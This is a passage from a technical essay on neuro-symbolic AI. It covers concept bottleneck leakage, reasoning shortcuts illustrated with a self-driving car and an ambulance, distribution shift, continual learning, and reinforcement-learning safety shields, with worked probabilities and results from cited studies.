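Marra and colleagues therefore see an advantage in keeping the rules explicit when the system is in use. They add that the resulting explanation is faithful to the symbolic computation but doesn't show how the network produced its symbols.

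### A right decision with a false reason

Suppose the car with the merged extractor stops for a child on a road with no traffic lights, after the extractor assigns 0.99 to "red light" and 0.01 to "pedestrian". The decision is right, and the log records exactly what the software did, but the recorded reason, a red light, is false. Marconato and colleagues describe a similar case.

The mistake is hard to notice because the entry is consistent with K, and since the car behaved well, nobody has much reason to compare the entry with the video. An engineer who counted the reasons in a thousand such entries would misjudge what the car had encountered.

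Correcting the explanation can be dangerous. If a passenger sees that there is no red light and sets "red light" to 0, the probability of stopping falls to 1 − 1 × 0.99 = 0.01, and the car drives toward the child. To prevent this, the passenger would also have to set "pedestrian" to 1.

### Concept bottlenecks and leakage

Concept bottleneck models rely on annotated concepts from the start. A network maps the input to scores for named concepts, and a second part computes the label from those scores alone. This second part is usually learned from data, whereas the driving system uses a handwritten rule.

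Koh and colleagues tested the design on knee x-rays, with ten concepts that radiologists use, such as bone spurs. It graded arthritis about as accurately as an ordinary network, with a typical error of 0.42 against 0.44 on a scale from 0 to 3. On photographs of 200 bird species, the best version named the wrong species 20% of the time, against 17.5% for the ordinary network, but it got only about 3% of the concepts wrong.

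A network can predict a concept accurately and still encode other information in its score, which researchers call leakage. Suppose a data set has two equally common labels, A and B, and pedestrians are equally common under both. The network could score images with a pedestrian 0.91 under A and 0.92 under B, and images without one 0.01 under A and 0.02 under B. The second decimal place then identifies the label, although a reader who sees only "pedestrian present" learns nothing about it.

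Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, defines this kind of leakage as

I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y)

where C is the true concept, Ĉ is the network's representation of it, Y is the label, and I measures how much one quantity reveals about another. In the example, the left side is 1 bit and the right side is 0. Leakage can also occur between concepts, when the score for one reveals more about another than the true concept would. Parisini, Chakraborti and Harbron (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, propose a measure for each kind.

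The merged extractor leaks in this sense too, because its "red light" score also carries information about pedestrians. But a learned second part can use information encoded in the second decimal place of a score, while K can't, because it treats 0.91 and 0.92 almost alike.

*Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) demonstrates this with two artificial data sets whose concepts are deliberately uninformative about the labels. A model with graded concept scores still classified most examples correctly. When the researchers rounded the scores to yes or no, accuracy fell to about 50%, as expected with uninformative concepts. However, *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) warns that leakage may persist even with yes-or-no concepts.

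Leakage is easy to miss because it doesn't lower accuracy. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a model that encodes the name of a basketball team in the concept "young", which helps it predict the label "male". To detect this, the researchers train one simple classifier on the true concepts and another on the predicted ones. If the second classifier predicts labels better, the predicted concepts must contain information that the true ones don't.

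Espinosa Zarlenga argues that some leakage is necessary, because lists of concepts are rarely complete. With 22 bird concepts, a model without leakage identified species with 47.6% accuracy. A model with 500 additional unnamed values reached 73.3% and predicted the concepts about equally well. It also responded properly when someone corrected a concept, because its training had penalised wrong species labels after the true concepts were filled in. Without that penalty, some leaky models barely responded to corrections.

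This is a good case for leaky models as classifiers, but about 26 points of accuracy come with values that a log of named concepts would leave out. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that a model without leakage also can't fully explain its predictions if its concepts are incomplete. That reply seems to confuse explaining a prediction with getting it right. The strict model's concepts account for the answer it gave, even though they may be too few to determine the right answer.

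### What in the image produced the concept?

A network can report a concept correctly for the wrong reason. For instance, it might report a pedestrian whenever it detects the stripes of a crossing. The log would be correct whenever someone was on the crossing, but it would not show that the network was responding to the stripes.

Researchers investigate this with saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most influence an output. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) reports that the whole bird influenced the concept "wing pattern", and that no saliency method highlighted the leg for "leg color". *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation* (2023) reports that different concepts often had similar maps. It warns that a user who sees only one map may wrongly believe that the model used the right features.

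These results may depend a lot on the data. *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?* (2024) points out that they come from a dataset in which all birds of a species share the same concept annotations. A photograph taken from behind can therefore be labelled "striped breast" even though the breast is not visible, which rewards a network for recognising the species and inferring the stripes from it. Annotating each image separately might give better results.

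In a study with 38 volunteers, *FaCT* (2025) found that showing people where a concept comes from raised their ratings of its interpretability. The increase was larger for concepts from a network's earlier layers, averaging about 0.5 points out of 5. The ratings measured whether people could find a meaning in a concept, which is easier than judging whether a decision was sound.

### Correcting the concepts

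If a model's decisions depend on its concepts in the way their names suggest, correcting a wrong concept should improve the prediction. Koh and colleagues simulated an expert by replacing predicted concepts with the true ones. On the x-rays, correcting two concepts lowered the typical error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. But in a model whose training had given the concepts little weight, using the true concepts slightly increased the error.

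*Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes a larger automated test, which raised the scores of all concepts annotated as present. Accuracy rose from 81.7% to 87.1% on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday images, and from 76.5% to 83.2% on birds. In a control that broke the match between names and scores, accuracy on birds fell to 53.5%, so the gains depended on each score measuring the concept it was named for. However, simulated experts make no mistakes, which is why Koh and colleagues call their own bird results optimistic.

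Real people gained less in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025), in which 12 people with expertise in dermatology diagnosed skin conditions and 104 others played blackjack, all with a model's advice. Participants' edits to the model's concepts often made the concepts more accurate, but neither group became significantly more accurate at its task. Only 14 of the dermatology group's 93 edits changed the model's diagnosis, so the model was evidently not very sensitive to the concepts they chose to edit. Blackjack players who edited concepts agreed with the model more often, which the researchers partly attribute to over-trust.

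*Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger test with 705 people. Participants classified emails as fraudulent or legitimate, or birds as one of two sparrow species. Each person received one of four kinds of support from a model that was right about 80% of the items. The table gives the participants' own accuracy.

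| Support | Emails | Sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Predicted label | 81% | 79% |
| Label and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Label and editable concepts | 83% | 83% |

On average, concepts added at most four points to the benefit of the label alone, and these differences were not statistically significant. More important for safety, when the model misclassified an email, people who could see its concepts were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for those who saw only the label. The concepts apparently helped some people realise that the model was wrong.

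About a third of the people who could edit concepts never did. When they were excluded, accuracy on the sparrows was 86%, significantly better than with the label alone. Those who used the feature may have been more motivated, though the same exclusion made no difference for emails. Bogani and colleagues conclude that the explanations help most when the task feels difficult, the concepts are easy to recognise and people actively use them.

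In the sparrow study, the researchers chose photographs in which every concept was visible and checked the annotations by hand. They did not systematically vary how often the model got its concepts wrong, so the study can't show how people respond to a system that is usually right for the wrong reasons.

### How much the field has tested

In *Neuro-Symbolic methods for Trustworthy AI*, Michel--Delétie and Sarker systematically reviewed papers from leading conferences in 2021 and 2022. From more than 10,000 papers, they selected 54 that used symbolic knowledge to make AI more trustworthy. Of these, 52 were about interpretability, one was about fairness, and one was about safety.

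The reviewers classified 34 methods, excluding those that learn rules from data, by how they produce explanations. Twenty-four built the explanation into the system's design, eight added it afterwards, and two were unclear. This supports the advocates' claim that the field mostly builds systems whose internal workings people can inspect.

The reviewers found far less evidence that the explanations work. They report that papers seldom checked whether explanations matched the actual decision process, and they cite only five with user studies. Without standard measures, they could not compare how explainable the methods were. Their conclusion that neuro-symbolic methods have immense potential for interpretability therefore rests mainly on how the systems are built. The review predates the experiments by Furby and Bogani and their colleagues, but those experiments tested concept bottlenecks with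 learned final steps, not systems with handwritten rules.

### Faults in perception and faults in the rules

The best argument for explicit traces is that people can check and dispute them. Suppose the car stops on an empty road and logs a red light. An engineer who finds no red light in the video knows that the extractor failed and needs more training. If the car stays at a real red light while a police officer waves it through, the concepts are correct but K lacks an exception for police officers. The engineer can add one, along with a concept for the officer's signal.

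If an ordinary network outputs only "stop", users can't tell these two faults apart. Marra and colleagues note that users can also correct the concepts in a trace and use the corrections to train the network further.

This works only if someone compares the log with the scene. Engineers tend to investigate bad decisions, but the car that stopped for a child and reported a red light was right to stop. To catch errors like this, they would also have to check a random sample of correct decisions. If one in 20 correct stops had a false reason in the log, a random sample of 60 would include at least one about 95% of the time.

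## Distribution shift: when encoded knowledge helps and when it fails

A car that learned from dashcam images of one city will sooner or later encounter fog, an unusual crowd, an emergency call or a traffic light without power. The third premise of the argument for reliability is that the car still obeys its rules and recognises its concepts in such conditions. Marconato, Bontempo and colleagues (2023), in *Neuro-Symbolic Continual Learning*, describe the examples a system encounters with a formula that helps to tell these changes apart:

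p(x, c, y) = p(y | c; K) × p(c | x) × p(x)

Here p(x) is the probability of encountering image x, p(c | x) gives the concepts it shows, and p(y | c; K) gives the label that follows from those concepts. The paper assumes that p(c | x) never changes, since a pedestrian remains a pedestrian in any weather and under any traffic law. The images and the rules can both change, and a different part of the system must handle each change.

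| What changes | Example for the car | What has to cope | What theory predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance of the inputs | fog, a new camera | the concept extractor | outputs still comply with K, but nothing in K prevents misreadings |
| Combinations or numbers of familiar concepts | a red light and a pedestrian together for the first time | mainly the extractor | K covers the new case exactly, provided the extractor recognises each concept in it |
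| The task | an ambulance that may cross red lights | engineers, who rewrite K and reuse the extractor | success if the grounding is correct |
| The world | a traffic light without power | whoever maintains K | the system goes on enforcing a rule that is no longer true |

### Fog, noise and rotated digits

Suppose a pedestrian crosses the road in thick fog, and the extractor gives "red light" and "pedestrian" a probability of only 0.1 each. The probability of stopping is then 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.19, so the car drives on and may hit the pedestrian. Its output, "no red light, no pedestrian, go", still satisfies K, because compliance depends only on the label and the reported concepts.

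Rules can sometimes make up for a weak signal. Suppose K also contains the rule that a traffic light shows either red or green (ignoring amber), and the extractor gives a distant light 0.4 for red and 0.1 for green. On its own, 0.4 is too low to report a red light. A constraint layer allows only two combinations, red without green (0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36) and green without red (0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06). After rescaling these to sum to 1, the probability of red is 0.36 / 0.42, or about 0.86.

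The same rule can strengthen a mistake. If glare on a red light makes the extractor output 0.2 for red and 0.3 for green, the rule raises the probability of green to 0.24 / 0.38, or about 0.63. The rule favours whichever reading is ahead, so it helps only when the extractor is right more often than wrong.

In *An Empirical Study on the Robustness of Knowledge Injection Techniques*, Rafanelli, Magnini and colleagues (2024) propose a measure of robustness for networks with added symbolic knowledge and apply it to several techniques on three datasets while gradually degrading the data. Degrading the data in a controlled way makes the techniques comparable. But fog or a new camera changes many properties of an image at once, so a system that tolerates artificial noise still needs testing on natural changes.

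*The Road to Generalizable Neuro-Symbolic Learning Should be Paved with Foundation Models* (2025) compares two ways to obtain concepts. The first trains an extractor on a specialised dataset inside a neuro-symbolic system such as Scallop. The second prompts a large pretrained model to name the symbols in an image, then uses a program to apply the rules to its answer. When the researchers added 3% random noise to the images in four datasets, the trained systems lost significantly more accuracy than the prompted ones.

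Both approaches apply explicit rules to the concepts, so the difference must come mainly from the extractor. The study suggests a reason with an example in which the systems had to add five handwritten digits, the last of which looked more like a 1 but counted as a 2. The trained system's sum was marked correct, while the prompted model's reading counted as an error. The researchers think the trained system had memorised peculiarities of the dataset, which would raise its score on the original images and lower it once the images changed.

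Correct background knowledge can even hurt performance. In *FF-NSL* (2021), a neural network read the digits in Sudoku grids, and a symbolic program learned the rules for a valid grid from those readings. The researchers rotated digits so that the network misread them. At the two highest levels of shift, 90% and 100%, a version given no facts about the layout of a Sudoku grid scored higher than two versions that had them. With fewer constraints, the program could find other rules that fitted the misread digits, which raised its score. Those rules would probably fail on upright digits.

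### Longer numbers and taller towers

The case for rules is much stronger when the concepts look the same and only their number or arrangement changes. For example, column-by-column addition works the same way for three digits as for 20. To find out whether systems can benefit from this, Liu, Xu and colleagues trained four systems to add handwritten three-digit numbers and tested them on longer ones (*Out-of-Distribution Generalization by Neural-Symbolic Joint Training*, 2023).

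NToC, the paper's own system, had to learn the rules of addition from examples, while DeepProbLog was given the correct rules in advance. The other two, LSTM and DNC, are neural networks with a memory. All four received the numbers one column at a time, starting with the ones column, and had 100 images of digits for initial training. The table gives the share of sums that were completely correct.

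| System | 5 digits | 10 digits | 20 digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| NToC (discovers the rules) | 91.2% | 82.9% | 68.6% |
| DeepProbLog (receives the rules) | 89.7% | 80.9% | timed out |
| DNC | 87.6% | 74.8% | 57.1% |
| LSTM | 81.6% | 61.1% | 35.1% |

Even NToC becomes less accurate as the numbers get longer, although the rules of addition stay the same. Adding two 20-digit numbers requires reading 40 digits correctly. If NToC read each image correctly 99.06% of the time and never made a mistake in adding, it would get 91.0% of 5-digit sums, 82.8% of 10-digit sums and 68.5% of 20-digit sums right (0.9906 to the powers of 10, 20 and 40). These figures almost exactly match the measured ones, so misread digits can explain nearly all its errors. Liu and colleagues also identify perception as the main source of error. When they built the test sums from digit images that the system had trained on,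 it got 91.9% of the 20-digit sums right.

The same arithmetic weakens the comparison with neural networks. A constant accuracy of 98.7% per image would give 87.7%, 77.0% and 59.2%, only slightly above the results for DNC. DNC therefore seems to have also learned to add numbers of almost any length, but with more errors per column. Every system received the numbers column by column, which already supplied a large part of the method.

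The rules made a bigger difference in the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle where a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The systems learned to predict the best next move from 1,000 examples with five disks, represented by handwritten digits, and then had to do the same with seven or nine. The best move follows from comparing the top disks on the three pegs, so a system that learns this can ignore the number of disks underneath. DeepProbLog, again with the correct rules, scored 89.0% and NToC 86.1%, against 79.3% for LSTM and 66.7% for DNC.

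The versions of LSTM and DNC used here date from 2014 and 2016 and are poor stand-ins for a large model of 2026. Liu and colleagues also chose them because they can handle sequences, not to match NToC in size. Comparing systems of equal size trained on the same data would separate the effect of the rules from that of the network, but such comparisons are hard to find.

Other studies had similar results. Marra and colleagues cite Neural Logic Machines, which learned to sort and to reason about graphs from small examples and then handled larger ones. *Neurosymbolic Object-Centric Learning with Distant Supervision* (2025) tested systems on images with digit counts that were absent from training. Its own model, which also has to find the digits in the image, generalised better than all the alternatives, and a simpler neuro-symbolic system did better than the purely neural ones. The researchers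 expect training on a wider range of digit counts to improve the results further, so systems with rules evidently still need varied training data.

*Deep Symbolic Learning* (2022) used much longer test inputs. Its system learned to add two-digit numbers, discovering both the digits and the rules, and the researchers then tested it on numbers with up to 1,000 digits. Another task was to decide whether a row of handwritten 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s. The system trained on rows of four images and got 98.7% right on rows of 20.

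That second test can't show whether the system reads the digits correctly. Suppose a network reads every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0, and then applies the correct rule. Flipping an even number of digits doesn't change whether the number of 1s is odd, so its answers are right for four images and for 20. For 21 images, every answer would be wrong. A test of generalisation has to include a change that would expose a wrong grounding, and a large increase in length doesn't always do that.

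### Can neural networks learn the rule themselves?

Marcus's copying network failed on odd numbers because it was trained only on even ones. More varied data can remove this kind of failure without anyone writing down a rule. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) studied language models whose training prompts followed simple rules about the roles of words. In some training sets, particular words always played the same role, so a model could get the right answers by memorising which word goes where. The test prompts reversed the roles.

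Models trained on fixed roles with a vocabulary of 100 words failed the reversed test. Models with a larger vocabulary passed it, however strongly the training data tied words to roles. The variety of the data apparently led them to learn the rule.

This is a serious objection to the claim that generalisation requires built-in rules. Mättas and colleagues point to evidence on the other side, including a 2025 study in which language models became less accurate on school mathematics problems after researchers changed the problems without changing their logic. But those results come from models that newer ones have since overtaken. With a rule in an inference layer, engineers can still be certain about the reasoning step, because they can read K and check that it covers an untested case. They have to rely on tests for a rule that a network has learned from data.

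### Correct sums from wrong digits

Even when K covers a new combination, the system can give the wrong answer if it has learned a reasoning shortcut. Marconato, Bontempo and their co-workers built a digit task to show this. A network first trains on four kinds of sum with even digits: 0 + 6, 4 + 6, 2 + 8 and 4 + 8. It then trains on sums of odd digits. The test includes new combinations, such as an even digit with an odd one.

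The four even sums don't determine the digits. For example, a network can make these errors:

| True digit | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported digit | 5 | 7 | 9 | 1 | 3 |

The network reads 0, 2 and 4 as digits five higher, and 6 and 8 as digits five lower. Each training sum pairs one digit from the first group with one from the second, so the errors cancel. For example, it reads 4 + 8 as 9 + 3 and still gets the correct total of 12. If it reads odd digits correctly, it reads 2 + 3 as 7 + 3 and outputs 10 instead of 5. This answer still complies with K, because 7 + 3 = 10. Every sum of an even and an odd digit will then be wrong by five.

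In the experiment, DeepProbLog trained without annotated digits and got only about 10% of the new combinations right. On a second task, it had to decide whether two computer-generated objects had the same colour, the same shape, both or neither. It scored about 25% on new combinations, the same as guessing among the four answers.

The objects arrived in stages, with two new colours at each stage. In the paper's simplified example, the first stage has grey and red objects and the second has green and blue ones. A network can label green objects as grey and blue objects as red, and still compare colours correctly within each stage. When a grey object and a green one later appear together, it outputs "grey, grey, same colour", which is wrong even though the rule for "same colour" is correct and the system follows it.

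### Is correct grounding enough?

Even a system that recognises its symbols may fail on problems that need several steps. Shahid and Rothe (2026), in *Grounding vs. Compositionality*, tested this by comparing two versions of a Logic Tensor Network on pictures of number puzzles such as Sudoku. The "grounding-only" version produced the finished solution in one step. The other improved its answer over many steps, and its training scored the result of every step. Both recognised about 95% of the digits used in training. The table gives the share of new puzzles each version solved.

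| Test | One step | Many steps |
|---|---|---|
| Clues use digits 5–9 after training on 0–4 | 8% | 62% |
| Arithmetic rules after training on Sudoku rules | 22% | 52% |
| Hard puzzles after training on easier ones | 4% | 36% |

Shahid and Rothe conclude that grounding is necessary but not sufficient, and that a system must also train for reasoning. When they gave the many-step version the correct symbols instead of pictures, it solved on average about eight fewer puzzles out of 50 than the version that learned from pictures. They suggest that coping with uncertain readings made the reasoning more robust.

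The name "grounding-only" is a little misleading, because this version trained on finished solutions as well as on recognising digits. The two versions also differ in how many steps they can take, so the results may mainly show that a single step isn't enough for a hard puzzle.

More importantly, both versions learn or approximate their reasoning. An exact Sudoku solver that receives the correct digits solves hard puzzles as reliably as easy ones, given enough time. The study gives reason for caution about systems in which a network does part of the reasoning, but not about a car that applies K exactly.

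In the test with digits 5 to 9, the many-step version solved 31 of 50 puzzles although it identified almost none of these digits correctly. It could still tell different digits apart, which is enough to check that no row contains the same digit twice. A model can therefore follow a rule without correctly identifying the symbols the rule applies to.

### The ambulance

When the task changes, engineers can rewrite K and keep the extractor. An ordinary network that maps images straight to "stop" or "go" has no rule to rewrite and would need new training. *Neurosymbolic Object-Centric Learning with Distant Supervision* includes tests of this kind that could not be run on any of the comparison systems. But a wrong grounding can also do the most damage when the extractor is reused.

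Marconato and colleagues illustrate this with an autonomous ambulance, which may cross red lights in an emergency but must still stop for pedestrians. In an emergency, the rule becomes

K = pedestrian ⇔ stop

and the probability of driving on is P(go) = 1 − P(pedestrian). Suppose there is a pedestrian on the road and no red light. One ambulance has a correct extractor, and the other has an extractor that swaps the two concepts.

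| Extractor | Red light | Pedestrian | P(stop), ordinary rule | P(go), emergency rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.92 | 0.1 |
| Swapped | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.92 | 0.8 |

The swap makes no difference under the ordinary rule, so both extractors were equally accurate in training. Under the emergency rule, the probability of driving on is 0.1 with the correct extractor and 0.8 with the swapped one. If the software chooses the more probable action, the ambulance with the correct extractor stops, and the one with the swapped extractor drives towards the pedestrian. The swapped extractor leads to the output "no pedestrian, go", which complies with the emergency rule.

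The second ambulance also makes the opposite mistake. At a red light with nobody on the road, it reports a pedestrian with probability 0.9 and waits when it should cross.

More testing under the ordinary rule can't reveal the swap, but a handful of emergency scenes with pedestrians would. A few are enough because the extractor makes the same mistake every time. Engineers therefore need at least a small test set with correct labels for the new task before they reuse a network with a new rule.

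The misread digits cause the same problem. A network that reads 4 as 9 and 8 as 3 gets their sum right but their product wrong (27 instead of 32). In 2023 experiments by Marconato, Vergari and their co-workers, a network trained with the semantic loss on a few sums alone scored 99.5 out of 100 (F1) for the sums and 0.0 for the digits. Training on a few products as well raised the digit score to 99.8. This remedy works well if engineers know the second task when they train the network.

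### Learning one task after another

Often a system has to learn new tasks as they arise. In this setting, called continual learning, it can store only a few examples from earlier tasks. Neural networks tend to lose old skills in the process, because training on a new task overwrites the weights those skills relied on. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting.

Marconato, Bontempo and their co-workers studied a series of nine tasks with pairs of handwritten digits. The first task contained only pairs that add up to 0 or 1, the next only those that add up to 2 or 3, and so on up to 16 and 17. The last task contained only the digits 7, 8 and 9, so a system could easily forget the others. The researchers designed the series to allow no reasoning shortcuts.

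They compared DeepProbLog, which was given the rule of addition, with a concept bottleneck model, which had to learn how to get from digits to sums. Both read the digits with a convolutional network, a standard design for images. The bottleneck model had the advantage of annotated digits in 10% of its training examples, while DeepProbLog had none. When trained on all the tasks at once, both models got about 96% of the sums right. The table shows their accuracy over the whole series when they learned the tasks one by one.

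| Training | Bottleneck model: sums | Bottleneck model: digits | DeepProbLog: sums | DeepProbLog: digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New task only | 11.7% | 36.2% | 6.9% | 6.7% |
| With replay of stored examples | 18.6% | 53.1% | 68.3% | 81.3% |
| With stored concepts as well (COOL) | 38.0% | 78.1% | 71.9% | 84.5% |

The replay method in the second row stores up to 1,000 old examples with the system's earlier outputs and mixes them into later training. It helped DeepProbLog far more than the bottleneck model. Later training can degrade DeepProbLog's ability to recognize a 2, but it can't change the addition rule, because the rule isn't stored in the weights. In the bottleneck model, later training can degrade both digit recognition and addition. This is some of the best evidence that encoded knowledge helps when conditions change, though the first row shows that the rule was of no use without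 replay.

The benefit depended on the absence of shortcuts. In the same study's tasks with the misread even digits and the confused colours, DeepProbLog had the correct rules and used replay, but it still scored about 10% and 25% on new combinations.

Annotating some of the concepts was not enough to solve the problem. When only labels were replayed, accuracy on new combinations stayed between 10% and 30%. The network learned good concepts from the annotations in one task and then corrupted them in the next, because wrong concepts could also produce the stored labels.

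The researchers' own method, COOL, stores the network's concept predictions for old examples and penalises later changes to them. They prove that the error on old tasks can't exceed the earlier network's error plus a constant times the change in its concept predictions. So if the earlier concepts were good and barely change, the network still performs well on old tasks, even if the rules differ from task to task.

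COOL raised accuracy on new combinations by about 40 percentage points in the digit task and 60 in the coloured-shape task. It needed annotated concepts for only 1% of the training examples, about 30 per digit task and 12 per shape task. The annotations are essential because preserving a wrong concept would make the mistake permanent.

In their 2026 overview, Marconato and colleagues imagine that a car that confuses pedestrians with red lights must also learn to stop at stop signs. Since its "red light" concept already covers more than red lights, further training may simply add stop signs to it. The car would then stop at every stop sign, but its concepts would be even less suitable for an ambulance.

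### When the rule is no longer true

A perfect extractor doesn't help if the rule itself has stopped matching the world. The rule that a traffic light shows either red or green is true until the power fails. Suppose the extractor correctly finds that a light is dark, and gives red a probability of 0.02 and green 0.03. The combinations are as follows:

| Red | Green | Extractor's probability | After the constraint layer |
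|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 0.9506 | 0 |
| yes | no | 0.0194 | 0.40 |
| no | yes | 0.0294 | 0.60 |
| yes | yes | 0.0006 | 0 |

The extractor assigns 95% probability to the correct answer, but the layer's rule excludes it. The layer then rescales the two tiny remaining probabilities, and the system reports a green light at a junction where no direction has one. Without the rule, the output would have been correct. In fog, the same rule turned a doubtful reading into a correct one, so whether it helps depends on the driving conditions.

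In the April 2026 tutorial *Neuro Symbolic AI and Complex Data*, Oneto, Navarin and colleagues note that many neuro-symbolic systems assume their constraints hold everywhere, although real environments change. They regard handling context-dependent rules and detecting when a rule needs revision as central to robust use. Marra and colleagues warn that incorrect or overly strict constraints can make a system worse, and call for research on how much generalisation depends on the encoded knowledge being valid in the new setting.

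The constraint layer's calculation can provide a warning. The permitted combinations for the dark traffic light had a total probability of only 0.0488 before rescaling, so the layer discarded about 95% of the probability the extractor had assigned. Engineers can record this total and investigate when it is unusually low. A low total means that the extractor's output conflicts with the rules, but it doesn't show which is wrong.

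This alarm works only with rules that exclude some combinations of concepts. The car's basic rule assigns a label to every combination, so the total is always 1. It was 1 when the car missed the pedestrian in the fog, and it would be 1 for the ambulance with the swapped concepts.

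## Guarantees: what shields and formal verification cover

Engineers can use a low total as a warning of a problem once the car is on the road, but they would rather prove in advance that the car can't make the most dangerous mistakes.

Unlike a test, which covers only the inputs someone has collected, a proof covers every input of a stated kind, however rare, as long as its assumptions hold. Anyone who has a network's weights can calculate its output for any image, but nobody can prove that the network finds every pedestrian, because nobody can define a pedestrian in pixel values.

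Researchers work around this either by putting a separate component between the network and the brakes, so that the proof doesn't depend on what the network has learned, or by analysing the network's own calculation and proving something more modest about it. Renkhoff, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Verification and Validation, Testing and Evaluations*, distinguish verification, which checks a system against its stated requirements, from validation, which checks that it delivers the desired result. Both workarounds are verification, so they take the requirements as given.

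### How a shield works

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. This is risky when the agent controls something physical. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, therefore placed a shield between the agent and its environment. In one of their examples, the agent opens and closes the inflow valve of a 100-litre hot-water tank and tries to save energy.

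Engineers start with a formal rule. The tank must never run dry or overflow, and to limit wear, the valve has to keep each new setting for at least three seconds. The rule is written in temporal logic, which adds operators such as G ("always") and X ("one second later") to ordinary logic:

G(level > 0) ∧ G(level < 100) ∧ G((open ∧ X close) → (XX close ∧ XXX close))

The last part means that if the valve is open now and closed a second later, it must stay closed for two more seconds. A matching clause sets the same rule for opening.

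Next, the engineers describe the environment. Between 0 and 1 litres flow out each second, and between 1 and 2 litres flow in while the valve is open. This model can be rough, but it has to include everything that can really happen. It leaves out energy use, which doesn't affect safety.

A program then treats the problem as a game in which the environment can choose any flow the model permits and the controller chooses the valve setting. The program finds all the states from which the controller can obey the rule forever, whatever the environment does. For the tank, the game had 602 states, and computing the shield took less than a second.

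The shield checks each action the agent proposes and allows it only if the next state is certain to be one of these safe states. Suppose the tank holds 94 litres and the agent proposes opening the valve. The valve would have to stay open for three seconds and could let in six litres, which would fill the tank to 100 litres and break the rule. The shield therefore blocks the valve from opening when the level is above 93 litres. A constraint layer that checked only the current level would have allowed the valve to open at 94 litres.

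If the shield blocks an action, it substitutes a safe one. The agent can also submit a ranked list of actions, and the shield picks the first safe one.

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that any agent behind such a shield obeys the rule, however badly it has learned. They also prove that the shield blocks an action only if, under the model, it could lead to a violation. In a simulation, a shielded car learned to drive around a block without hitting a wall, while an unshielded one was still crashing at the end of training. The shield has to stay on after training, because the agent may never have learned to avoid the actions that the shield replaced.

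The proof holds only if the model of the environment is right. If a pipe bursts and the tank loses five litres a second, it can run dry even though the shield works as designed. The shield also needs correct information about the current state. In one experiment, the agent played the submarine game Seaquest from images of the screen, but the shield took the depth and oxygen level directly from the simulator. A shield for a car on a real road would have to rely on the car's sensors.

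### Shields for uncertain sensors

Yang, Marra and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields*, criticise the common assumption of perfect sensors. A conventional shield needs yes-or-no facts, so it has to round a 0.4 probability of fire down to "no fire". Their shield uses the probability itself to adjust how often the agent chooses each action:

π⁺(a | s) = π(a | s) × P(safe | s, a) / P_π(safe | s)

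Here π(a | s) is the probability that the agent chooses action a in situation s. The rules and sensor readings together give P(safe | s, a), the probability that the action is safe. The denominator is the average of P(safe | s, a) over all actions, weighted by π(a | s).

In the paper's example, an obstacle is ahead with probability 0.8, and accelerating towards it causes a crash with probability 0.9. Accelerating is therefore safe with probability 1 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.28. For simplicity, suppose the only alternative is braking, which is always safe, and the agent chooses each action half the time.

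| Action | Chosen before | Probability of being safe | Chosen after |
|---|---|---|---|
| accelerate | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.22 |
| brake | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.78 |

The probability of a safe choice rises from 0.64 to 0.84, but the car still accelerates about one time in five. Yang and colleagues prove that this adjustment never makes an agent less safe by the shield's own estimate. This guarantee is much weaker than the one for the water tank.

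The experiments combined the method with a training penalty for unsafe choices and tested it on three simple games. The sensors were neural networks with more than 99% accuracy. Over all of training, the agents broke the safety rules 51% less often than agents without a shield, and 25% less often than agents with a conventional one. With perfect sensors, the reduction compared with no shield was almost the same (50%), so sensor errors can't explain most of the remaining violations.

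A more likely cause is that the shield checked only the next step. In a car-racing game, the sensors detected grass near the car but not the car's inertia, so an action that looked safe could still carry the car off the track. Even with perfect sensors, the conventional shield led to 18% more violations than using no shield.

Looking further ahead reduced violations in a version of Pacman, but the cost grew quickly. Violations in the table are on a normalised scale.

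| Steps ahead | Sensors | Circuit size | Evaluation time | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 116 | 0.01 s | 0.82 |
| 2 | 12 | 1,073 | 0.08 s | 0.65 |
| 3 | 24 | 8,246 | 0.66 s | 0.57 |
| 4 | 40 | 373,676 | 27.39 s | not reported |

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding*, Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues (2026) avoid this growth by judging whole manoeuvres, such as driving to the next junction. The safety of a manoeuvre is the product of the safety of its steps, averaged over the ways it might unfold. A manoeuvre of twenty steps, each 99% safe, is only 82% safe (0.99^20). A shield that checks only one step ahead would not detect this accumulated risk.

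A second network learns to estimate this product from experience, so nobody needs a full model of the environment. On a simulated map of 23 × 23 squares, the car was sometimes forced to repeat its previous move, as if by inertia. Shielding whole manoeuvres led to 98% fewer violations than shielding single steps when the second network had trained beforehand, and 75% fewer when it learned during the experiment. On a larger map of 43 × 43 squares, the agent with the one-step shield never learned to reach its goal.

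Ascari and colleagues assume correct rules and noise-free sensors. They prove that the exact safety value exists and that repeated calculation reaches it, but the network only approximates this value, so the learned part of their shield can be wrong.

### Accepting some risk

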